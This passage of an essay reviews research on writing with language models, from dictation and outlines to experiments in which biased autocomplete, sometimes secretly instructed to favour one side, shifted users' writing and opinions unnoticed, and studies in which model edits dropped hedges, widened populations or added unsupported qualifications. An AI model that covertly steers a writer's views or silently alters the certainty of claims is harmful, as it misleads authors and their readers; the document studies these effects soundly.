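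Outlines have stronger support, because they improved students' texts both in Kellogg's 1990 experiment and in an earlier one, reported in *Writing Performance* (Kellogg, 1987). In the earlier experiment, college students wrote letters with or without a written outline. Those who made an outline also spent more time turning their ideas into sentences, but they were no more efficient overall. Starting with a rough draft rather than a polished one made no difference to quality.

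An experiment by Quinlan (2002), which Leijten and Van Waes also review, compared planning with speech recognition. Forty children aged 11 to 14, half of whom had difficulty writing, composed stories by hand and by speech recognition, with and without planning in advance. Speech recognition helped the children who had difficulty write longer stories but did not improve the stories of fluent writers. Planning improved the stories of both groups.

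For people who already write fluently, then, the evidence suggests that planning matters much more than whether they use their hands or their voice.

### Why a language model is not a typist

Gould's participants formed their own sentences whether they dictated or wrote. His experiments changed only who put the words on the page, so they can't show what happens when a language model forms the sentences, as when a researcher talks into a phone and gets back a finished paragraph. The table shows who does what in several ways of producing a text.

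| Way of working | Planning | Formulation | Putting words on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | Author | Author | Author |
| Dictating to a typist | Author | Author | Typist |
| Dictating to software that tidies the transcript | Author | Mostly the author | Software |
| Giving a model spoken notes | Author and model | Model | Model |
| Answering a model's questions | Shared, with the model choosing the questions | Model | Model |

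Suppose the biologist with the tumour drug dictates, "Inflammation was lower too, but we only measured it at the end, so it may be a result of the smaller tumours." A typist types that sentence. If the biologist instead gives a model only "inflammation lower too", the model has to supply the link between the two findings, and the biologist may never think of the caveat.

The Groningen results make it reasonable to argue that authors who dictate a detailed outline can safely leave the sentences to a model, because planning is what matters. But Gould's two-thirds probably includes planning that people do between sentences as well as before the first one, so an author who gives a model a few spoken notes does only the early planning.

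Gould's tasks also limit what one can infer about research. Participants composing his one-page letters mostly had to express something they already knew, and raters judged how good or effective each letter was, not whether the participant had discovered anything while composing it.

In a better test, researchers would plan a discussion section and then either dictate it word for word or give a model spoken notes to write up. Then, without looking at the text, they would list their explanations for the results and the objections to each. If both groups listed the same number of good explanations and objections, that would be evidence that authors lose little when a model turns their notes into prose.

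### Speaking to a model that writes the draft

Researchers have begun to study tools of this kind, though mostly to find out whether people like them and how they use them.

Even light tidying of a transcript can lose information. Some dictation programs now use a language model to rewrite what a person said before passing it to another model. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compared typed and spoken questions and found that this rewriting did more harm than any other disturbance it measured, including typing errors. The experiment used synthetic speech and open models that are small by current standards, and it tested question answering, not drafting. Still, a rewrite that removes a detail needed to answer a question could presumably also remove a caveat from a scientific claim.

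*StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious tool that interviews the author. It asks one spoken question at a time, chooses the next based on the answers so far, and then writes the draft. Its designers built it for composing emails while walking or cooking, and they deliberately had the model plan and keep track of the text. The questions ask for facts and are not supposed to suggest wording.

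Twenty-five participants each wrote an email and a reply with StepWrite, with Microsoft Word's dictation feature and with ChatGPT's voice mode. They reported the least mental effort with StepWrite and revised its drafts the least. El Alaoui and colleagues also found that StepWrite's drafts were closer to what the participants meant, but they measured this by comparing the drafts with the participants' revised versions. A draft would therefore score well whether it captured the participant's meaning or the participant accepted a meaning that the model had supplied.

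StepWrite's questions might help people think, much as prompts to consider an alternative claim helped pupils classify animals. More than 77% of the questions contributed something essential to the final text. But the people answering them did not have to work out what a reader would need to know, and in Flower and Hayes's theory that work is a source of new ideas. This matters little for an email about a meeting, but in a research paper the author's most valuable contribution may be a point that none of the model's questions covered.

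*Say What?* (2026) studied programming students who gave a model instructions by voice or by keyboard. One student reported thinking more about what the code needed to do when speaking than when writing. Others preferred typing because they could review and edit an instruction before sending it, and overall the students were much more positive about typing. These impressions may be unreliable, since the novice dictators in Gould and Boies's experiment misjudged their own letters at first.

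*Rambler in the Wild* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to academic practice. Twelve academic or creative writers, none native speakers of English, each used a dictation tool called Rambler to write three pieces of at least 500 words over about ten days. Rambler's model removes hesitations, completes broken sentences and smooths transitions. On request, it also splits, merges or expands passages.

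The writers worked in two ways. In personal writing such as diaries, they tended to say everything in detail first and then have the model reorganize it. One participant described a whole day's itinerary, and the tool split the account into three events. This is fairly close to dictating to a typist, because the participant had already put the content into sentences, but the participant then asked the model to add details.

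In academic writing and other writing for an audience, the writers tended to dictate an outline and have the model expand it. One participant, replying to a letter, dictated five short points and told the model to turn each into a full paragraph with an example at the beginning or end. Each point grew from one sentence to about five. If a researcher did this with a discussion section, the model would write most of the sentences and might also choose the examples.

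The expanded text sometimes prompted further thought. One participant preparing a project presentation dictated points from existing slides and had the model develop them. Reading the result reminded the participant of omitted details and led to changes in both the script and the slides. Yang and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the participant would have remembered the same details, or different ones, by talking the presentation through alone.

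## How a model's suggestions pull the author's opinions

A model's draft can remind authors of points they had forgotten, as it did for the participant who was preparing a presentation. It can also move them towards claims they would not have made on their own, even if they rewrite much of the draft.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Psychologists use the term anchoring for the tendency of a final judgement or text to stay close to a starting point that came from somewhere else. Research on advice measures how far a person moves with a ratio:

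weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the biologist rates the evidence that the drug works by reducing inflammation at 30 out of 100. A model suggests a sentence that implies a rating of 70, and the biologist settles on 46. The biologist has moved 16 of the 40 points toward the model's rating, so the weight given to the suggestion is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the biologist had ignored the suggestion and 1 if they had adopted it completely.

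A high weight can be reasonable. If the suggestion mentions a relevant experiment the biologist had forgotten, moving towards 70 may be sensible. The measure shows only how much influence the advice had, not whether that influence was justified.

The formula also needs an initial view, and an author who starts from a model's draft has never recorded one. The biologist might start from the model's paragraph, find 70 too strong and lower it to 55. The file history would show an author correcting a model by 15 points, and the biologist would probably remember it that way. But if the biologist would have said 30 without the draft, the weight of advice is (55 − 30)/(70 − 30), or about 0.63.

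Yan notes the same difficulty in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), an experiment with trainee teachers. Some of them saw an AI recommendation before giving any answer. When they agreed with it, Yan could not tell whether they had followed it or would have chosen that answer anyway.

A model's influence is easy to see when people give their own answer before seeing the model's. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

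Asking people for their initial opinions can affect the result, because they may stick to a view once they have stated it. Researchers can avoid this by giving suggestions to a randomly chosen group and using the average opinion of everyone else in place of the missing initial views. This shows how far the group's average opinion moved, but not which members changed their minds.

### Experiments with opinionated assistants

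The first experiments on biased suggestions were about reviews. *When Stereotypes GTG*, a paper on gender bias in predictive text, describes work by Arnold and colleagues in which people wrote more positive reviews when the model's suggestions were skewed positive and more negative reviews when they were skewed negative.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that such suggestions could also change opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion. A third wrote without help. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue their text once they had paused for about a second and a half. For one group, hidden instructions told the model to argue that social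 media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

A separate group of 500 judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, each assistant shifted the opinion in the posts by half a standard deviation.

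The participants' own opinions also shifted, but less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant answered that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Attitudes shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in both directions, less than half the shift in the text. The smaller change in opinion is some reassurance about what people come to believe, but it doesn't lessen the effect on what they publish.

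Few participants noticed the bias, even among those whose own view contradicted the assistant's. Only 30% of that group found the suggestions unbalanced, and about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument. To avoid committing people to an answer, Jakesch and colleagues asked only after the task what participants had believed before it. These recollections differed slightly between the groups, in the direction of the assistant's view. An author who tries to recall an initial view after reading a model's draft may misremember it in the same way.

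Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026. The 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group received no suggestions but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

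On a five-point scale, the participants with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group. If someone would otherwise have answered 3 and the model's suggestions favored a 5, that shift would be a weight of advice of about 0.25. The list of arguments had a smaller effect than the suggestions. About 30% of the participants with suggestions accepted none, but their attitudes also shifted.

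In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, which gave them a baseline that the 2023 study lacked. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Their attitudes moved towards the model's side, while the control group's did not. Nobody yet knows whether the change lasts, because the researchers measured only short-term effects.

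Most participants again failed to notice the bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants about the bias before the task and explained it to others straight afterwards. Contrary to their expectations, neither measure reduced the shift. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also tested warnings in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In one of their studies, with 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing a model's paragraph, while a control group saw no notice. The notices had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it to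 their own.

Warnings can work in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduced the bias people acquired from an AI when classifying images of tissue samples by the share of dark cells. Participants in that task can respond to a warning by looking at the cells again, but an essayist has nothing comparable to check and can't easily correct for an influence of unknown size. A researcher writing up results is in between, since they can use the data to check whether tumours shrank, for example, but not to determine how interesting that result is.

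The form of the suggestion matters too. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared complete answers from a model with outlines. Participants' texts resembled the model's in vocabulary, structure and sentiment about particular aspects of the topic, most strongly when they had seen a complete answer. Similarity in overall meaning rose less consistently. This suggests that a researcher who asks for a finished discussion section will stay closer to the model's text than one who asks for a list of points to cover.

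### How suggestions enter sentences people write themselves

Participants in the 2023 experiment wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how the assistant could still have influenced them so much. They interviewed 19 new participants, who used a similar assistant and then watched a replay of their own session. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the original data.

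The interviewees said they would normally have used a pause to think of their next point, but now a sentence appeared and they checked whether they agreed with it, which they easily could. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another found the suggestions convincing and "started thinking less about the pros". A third read the first few suggestions in full before accepting them, then came to trust the assistant and pressed tab without reading the whole sentence.

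People also added their own material to suggestions. After accepting a generic sentence about social media connecting people, one participant felt a need to explain why and wrote about personal experience. Suggestions could determine the topic even when people disagreed with them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's suggestions responded by arguing against them.

The reanalysis supports these accounts. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics. When a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the participant had written about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high.

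Part of that association may arise because people's writing shaped the suggestions they saw. The assistant continued whatever people had typed, so someone who started writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it also suggests that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

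A model's suggestions may affect a research paper more by steering what it discusses than by changing the author's opinion outright. A biologist writing about a tumour drug might reject a false sentence about inflammation but still accept a true one and develop it for two paragraphs. The discussion section would then be about inflammation, and it might never mention an explanation the model had not suggested, such as the drug cutting off the tumour's blood supply.

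### Why opinions move

Participants who read the model's arguments as a list changed their opinions less than those who saw them as suggestions, so the arguments' persuasiveness can't explain the whole effect. It may explain part of it, since biased models can change opinions without any shared writing. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues in which conversations altered people's political views.

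That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Participants read the list once, before starting, whereas suggestions kept arriving when they were looking for something to say, so they may have paid more attention to the suggested arguments or seen them more often. Jakesch and colleagues also doubt persuasion by content because it should build up gradually, while the posts in their experiment leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. But one good argument may be enough to persuade someone, and a suggestion could appear before a participant had finished that sentence.

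People may also persuade themselves by writing. In comments to Dolan, Williams-Ceci listed three ways this could happen. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from the text, as they would infer someone else's. Or writing one side of an argument may bring more of that side to mind. Any of these would help explain why suggestions had more effect than a list. They could also explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, if those people wrote their own sentences on the topics the model had raised. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these mechanisms, and reading the suggestions may have been enough to shift opinions.

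The most mundane explanation is that paid participants accept suggestions to save effort and finish quickly. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant did influence the text more when people spent less than 160 seconds on their post than when they took four to six minutes (0.38 against 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). But people who accept many sentences also finish sooner, so their haste may partly result from relying on the assistant. The effect on the slower writers was also still substantial.

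Participants accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% faster, because they spent so long reading its suggestions. The assistant did spare them the work of thinking of something to say. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said that inventing a sentence takes more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree.

In Röttger and colleagues' main study, participants often chose a model's writing over their own, which is hard to explain by effort alone. The 1,501 British participants rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a full paragraph before they received one from a model. They could edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but did so only 23% of the time, and usually made minor changes. They preferred to use the model's version in 63% of cases, even though they had already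 written their own and could have used it with no extra effort. In about half of those cases, they said the model's version reflected their opinion better, although readers, on average, took the model-assisted paragraphs to express more extreme views.

Saving effort therefore explains part of the shift in the text but little of the shift in attitudes. Self-persuasion fits the attitude results best, with writers using the model's arguments to persuade themselves.

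### Asking the model before or after thinking

Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. Several experiments have tested this practice of writing first and using AI second.

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of arguments supporting a health claim, for example that urinating on a jellyfish sting can make it worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The table gives the averages.

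| Measure | Model from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Word overlap with the model's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Feeling of ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit given to oneself (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Confidence in one's own creativity afterwards (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The differences in ownership, credit and confidence are statistically significant. Participants who used the model immediately also became less confident in their creativity during the task, while the confidence of the others barely changed. One participant who had the model from the start felt that putting in any thought was pointless because the model was so fast.

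The results on the ideas themselves are weaker. The difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed statistical significance. Qin and colleagues describe it as a loss of original ideas, but they counted every distinct idea, including those from the model. Each participant's ideas were about equally varied in both groups. Lower overlap is also partly a result of the design, because participants can't copy from a model they haven't seen yet. Since everyone used the model at some point, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without it.

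In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 people to groups and analysed 659 of them. Participants wrote essays on whether to ban private cars from city centres or whether to introduce a four-day working week. For one group, the software hid the model until they had submitted a position and an outline. They then had to compare their points with the model's, record at least one disagreement and rewrite the text in their own words. The researchers told a second group to use the model's output with minimal changes, and another group wrote without AI.

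Raters scored each essay from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written it. Essays by people who started with their own position scored 0.78 points higher for reasoning than essays by people who adopted the model's text, and 0.61 higher for range of perspectives, but only 0.21 higher for originality. So authors who form a position before using the model can still get a better text from it.

Everyone wrote a second essay without AI 15 to 20 minutes later. Those who had adopted the model's text scored slightly lower on reasoning (0.38 points) than the group that had never used AI, and they covered fewer perspectives. Those who had started with their own position did not fall below the group without AI. Liu and colleagues stress that this is an immediate effect and may not last. They also point out that the order of work was not the only difference, because those who started with their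 own position also had to compare, argue and rewrite, while those who adopted the model's text did almost none of this. The result supports that whole way of working, and the outline alone might achieve much less.

Yan's experiment varied the order more cleanly and also varied the quality of the advice. The trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in each of 12 classroom scenarios. In one scenario, a pupil rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

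When the advice was misleading, trainees who had answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of ending up with both the plan and the reason that experts favoured, compared with those who saw it first. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Answering first could still do some harm when the advice is good, because people can also anchor on their own first answer. An author who commits to a wrong explanation before consulting a model may defend it against a correct suggestion. The evidence is stronger for protection against bad advice, which authors need because a model writes good and bad explanations equally fluently.

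### From public issues to an author's own findings

The participants in the autocomplete experiments were mostly lay people who spent a few minutes writing about a public issue. Researchers' opinions should be harder to change, because researchers know their subject, work on a paper for weeks or months, have a reputation to lose, and have co-authors and reviewers who may object to an unsupported claim.

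Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as a topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. A researcher usually has very firm views on what the experiment measured. But a paper also contains many judgements on which its author has no settled opinion, such as how important the finding is, which of two explanations to discuss first, or whether a limitation deserves a sentence or a paragraph. The biologist may be as undecided on these questions as the participants were about social media.

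Whether expertise protects authors depends on why their opinions move. If they are persuaded mostly by the model's arguments, an expert can recognize a bad argument and is right to accept a good one. If they mostly persuade themselves, expertise could make things worse, because a biologist can think of evidence for a suggested mechanism faster than a lay person can. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, considers knowing how language models work as another possible defence, but the failed warnings give little reason to expect much from it.

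The assistants in these experiments were also unusually one-sided. In ordinary use, nobody secretly instructs a model to argue that a drug works by reducing inflammation. Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second hidden instruction because the model otherwise tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite view. That model is old, but its tendency to follow the writer suggests another risk for researchers. A model that continues an author's argument may strengthen a hypothesis the author already favours, and authors are least likely to question suggestions they agree with.

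Some of the evidence comes closer to research. Yan's participants were training for a profession and made judgements that belong to it, although they were still students. Röttger and colleagues' main results held when they left out cases in which writers reported low knowledge of the issue, but the remaining cases only required a self-rating above 50 out of 100, which is far from expertise. In Da Silva and colleagues' experiment on scientific writing, traces of a model's text survived editing. This is a form of anchoring, but the traces were of style, which may have little to do with anyone's opinion of the findings.

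None of these experiments recorded what researchers believed about their own results before and after reading a model's draft. Authors could easily do this by writing down their main claim, preferred explanation and confidence in each before asking for a draft, then comparing these notes with the paper they submit. Some of the changes would be improvements, and authors would know which ones came from the model.

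## What model editing does to claims and arguments

Researchers who compared texts before and after a model edited them have reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Some report that the content stays the same. Others report that the meaning changes, even though polishing ought to be the safest way to use a model, because the author has already written the ideas down.

### Essays on money and self-driving cars

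Much of the evidence that language models change a text's meaning comes from two essay studies in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. The other 45 wrote without a model.

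The researchers then divided the 55 participants into 28 light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 27 heavy users. A larger model, GPT-4o, labelled each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

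Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, yet they were just as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings were similar to the control group's, and so was the meaning of their essays, as measured by embeddings.

Randomization makes the 55 people with access comparable to the 45 without it, but it doesn't do the same for the 27 heavy users, because they chose to rely on the model. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness has more reason to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. The experiments with opinionated assistants are better evidence that a model can change a text's position, because each person got an assistant at random.

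In the second study, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas. The students therefore did not choose how much to use a model.

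Researchers compared the embeddings of students' essays before and after revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. Language models' revisions moved the essays further and in a common direction, into a region where none of the students' essays lay. The shift was smaller but still present when the researchers asked the models only for grammar edits.

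In one of the paper's examples, a student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that "perhaps" America was not ready for them. When editing the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and wrote that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the comparison, removed "perhaps" and turned a doubt about the technology into a condition for adopting it. It also weakened the argument, because a country has less reason to wait if the benefits are at least as large as the drawbacks.

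An example like this shows that such a change can happen, but not how often. The embeddings cover all 86 essays, but they don't show whether any conclusion changed. The models also made the essays more formal, with more adjectives and far fewer pronouns, and this shared change in style could move all the embeddings in the same direction.

The instructions also called for more change than their labels suggest. For "minimal" edits, the researchers told the models to rewrite the essay and keep it to a similar length. Claude Haiku's "minimal" edits averaged 0.57 on the Jensen-Shannon measure of change in wording, compared with 0.48 when the researchers simply asked it to revise the essay. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3.

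A model asked to revise an essay's grammar may also act on any comments it receives about the argument. When the researchers left out the expert's comments, the three models' grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 in one of the embeddings. With the comments, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved them by 0.033 and 0.042. An author who pastes in reviewers' comments and asks for a language check may therefore get a more thorough rewrite than intended.

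All three models were small, cheap versions that their developers have since replaced. The study is good evidence that an editing request can change an essay's conclusion, but it can't show how often current models do this to a research paper.

### How the content can survive while the meaning changes

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that models keep a text's core content when they polish it but make different people's writing styles more alike. Their research covers more than 880,000 texts, but most of these are from an analysis of trends over time. For the editing experiment on style, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 computer science abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories, all from before ChatGPT.

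The researchers scored each text's writing complexity by averaging five features, including how varied its vocabulary is and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Rewriting typically reduced the variance by 21–50%. Because variance uses squared distances, a typical text's score ended up about 11–29% closer to the average. However, when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, though this could be due to chance.

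The finding that content survived rests mainly on embeddings. Sourati and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each original and its rewritten version, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts, but no abstracts, and rated them 2.97 out of 3 on average, where 3 meant that only minor information differed.

Such scores can stay high even if every text moves in the same direction. Suppose two drafts have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a model's edits change them to (1, 0, 0.25) and (0, 1, 0.25). Each edited draft has a similarity of 1/√1.0625, or 0.97, with its original, so by this standard the edits preserved the content. But both drafts moved by the same amount in the third dimension, where both originals had a value of zero.

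Sourati and colleagues asked whether a text remained close to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether a model changed a text more than a student would have, and whether it changed all the texts in the same way. The two groups could therefore have edited the same essays and still reported different results. They also used different models, kinds of text and instructions, so some of the disagreement may be real.

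An essay's claim can also change while similarity stays high, since losing one word, such as the student's "perhaps", barely affects the embedding of the whole essay. Sourati and colleagues' own results suggest that something besides complexity changed. They trained programs to guess the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches. After a model rewrote the speeches, the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. The rewriting could have changed only the style of the speeches, but the similarity scores can't show whether it did.

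Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured the certainty of a claim directly, treating it as separate from the claim's content. A test of content may not distinguish a sentence reporting evidence that X may cause Y from one concluding that X causes Y, because both connect the same two things. But a reader who relies on the second sentence may stop looking for other causes.

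Researchers asked five widely used models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings, a task that gives a model little reason to change the message. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version of each sentence expressed greater certainty, without knowing which was the original. Certainty changed in 37.5–64% of the sentences, depending on the model. In a second task, the models rewrote the findings as news. Across both tasks, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

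The judgements are somewhat subjective. When 129 people compared 240 pairs of sentences, they agreed only weakly with one another, although GPT-5.4 mini matched their average opinion better than a typical participant did. Many readers may therefore not notice a small difference in certainty.

The same bias appeared in longer texts. When Belem and colleagues had the models paraphrase, simplify or summarize 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, and increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. The researchers regard this as initial evidence because they validated their method less thoroughly for whole abstracts than for sentences.

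Larger models also changed the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did this to 56% of findings, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing only reduced the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so there was no longer a bias on average, but a paraphrase could still make an author's main result sound more or less certain.

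### A sentence that loses a hedge and gains a population

A small edit can change both how certain a claim is and whom it covers. Suppose the biologist with the tumour drug tested it only on young male mice and writes in the abstract, "The drug may slow tumour growth in young male mice." A model polishes this to "The drug slows tumour growth in mice." The new sentence is shorter and easier to read. The two changes are listed separately in the table.

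| Change | Resulting sentence | What the biologist would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| None | The drug may slow tumour growth in young male mice. | That the results so far point to an effect |
| Hedge dropped | The drug slows tumour growth in young male mice. | That the effect is real and not due to chance or a flaw in the experiment |
| Population widened | The drug may slow tumour growth in mice. | That females and older mice could plausibly respond too |
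| Both | The drug slows tumour growth in mice. | That the effect is real, and that females and older mice respond too |

Suppose the biologist is 70% confident that the drug works in young males and, if it does, 60% confident that it works in other mice too. The biologist's confidence in the polished claim is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The original sentence fairly reported a promising result, but the polished one states as fact something the biologist thinks is more likely false than true.

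If another laboratory found no effect in female mice, the polished sentence would be wrong but the original would still be true. A reader who sees only the abstract might plan an experiment on females without realizing that nobody had tested them.

This edit would be hard to catch. The model only removed words and changed a verb ending, so the sentence contains none of the vocabulary that identifies a model's writing. An author checking it for errors would find good grammar and no invented facts. The methods section would still mention young male mice, so the abstract's wider claim would look like ordinary shorthand.

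Human authors also leave out such details, and journalists do it often. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research that found people exaggerated about 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in other media. A model could make the problem worse by introducing the exaggeration before the paper is published, and readers would then take it for the author's own judgement.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models extend findings to a wider population than the one studied. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26–73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

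These rates come from summaries, which have to leave something out, so they don't apply to polishing a paragraph. They are more relevant to authors who have a model write the abstract from a finished paper, because an abstract is a summary. Developers have since replaced the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, so the trend they saw among the newer ones may not have continued.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, might reduce the problem. But Belem and colleagues found that lowering it made changes in certainty more common. The two results concern different errors, so a low temperature might help keep a claim to the population studied while making the model more likely to change how strongly the claim is hedged. Most authors use a chatbot that doesn't offer the setting.

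### Requests that strengthen claims and requests that weaken them

The wording of a request can make a claim stronger or weaker. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a paper about a system for writing scientific manuscripts, includes a small test in which two models received carefully hedged paragraphs, the data behind them, and a request to make each paragraph "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal." The models strengthened the claims in all 45 cases, and one, GPT-4o mini, added 54 superlatives and removed hedges from every paragraph.

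Asking for "compelling" text arguably means asking for that, and the researchers invented the paragraphs for the test. But the two models still removed 29 and 11 hedges while tidying the prose, even under stricter rules meant to keep the text faithful to the evidence.

The newest evidence suggests the opposite. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models, including current ones, revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. A program then compared each claim with the original and counted qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support. The table shows some of the results.

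| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words of result analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 17% | 1.0% | 0.18 |

The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 such qualifications per 100 words, as did GPT-4o's revisions. GPT-6 Astra added more than 30 times as many and sometimes wrote explicitly that the evidence did not establish the authors' claims.

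When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, none of the models added unsupported qualifications, and the six models in this comparison softened 3–11% of the claims. With most requests that mentioned review, they softened 14–33%. Asking for a scientifically accurate paragraph had a similar effect on qualifications, so mentioning reviewers is not the only trigger. The effect was strongest when the request told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

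Liao and colleagues mainly measured retreat, so the results on polishing don't rule out the increases in certainty that Belem and colleagues found. The same model might weaken a few claims and strengthen others in a single edit.

Weakening a claim may also improve it. Two PhD students read the full papers to check 58 claims that GPT-6 Astra had revised to address reviewers' likely concerns. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. The changes were warranted whenever both students considered the original claim overstated or contradicted by the paper, and unnecessary in all four cases where both considered it supported. The students agreed that only 18 of the changes were retractions, although the program had flagged 46, so the model may retract claims less often than the table suggests.

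One unnecessary change was to a paper that compared research summaries for lay readers. The paper's readability scores confirmed that the summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified the research more than others did. GPT-6 Astra replaced this conclusion with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The model was given only one paragraph, and the evidence was elsewhere in the paper. An author who pastes a single paragraph into a chatbot creates the same problem.

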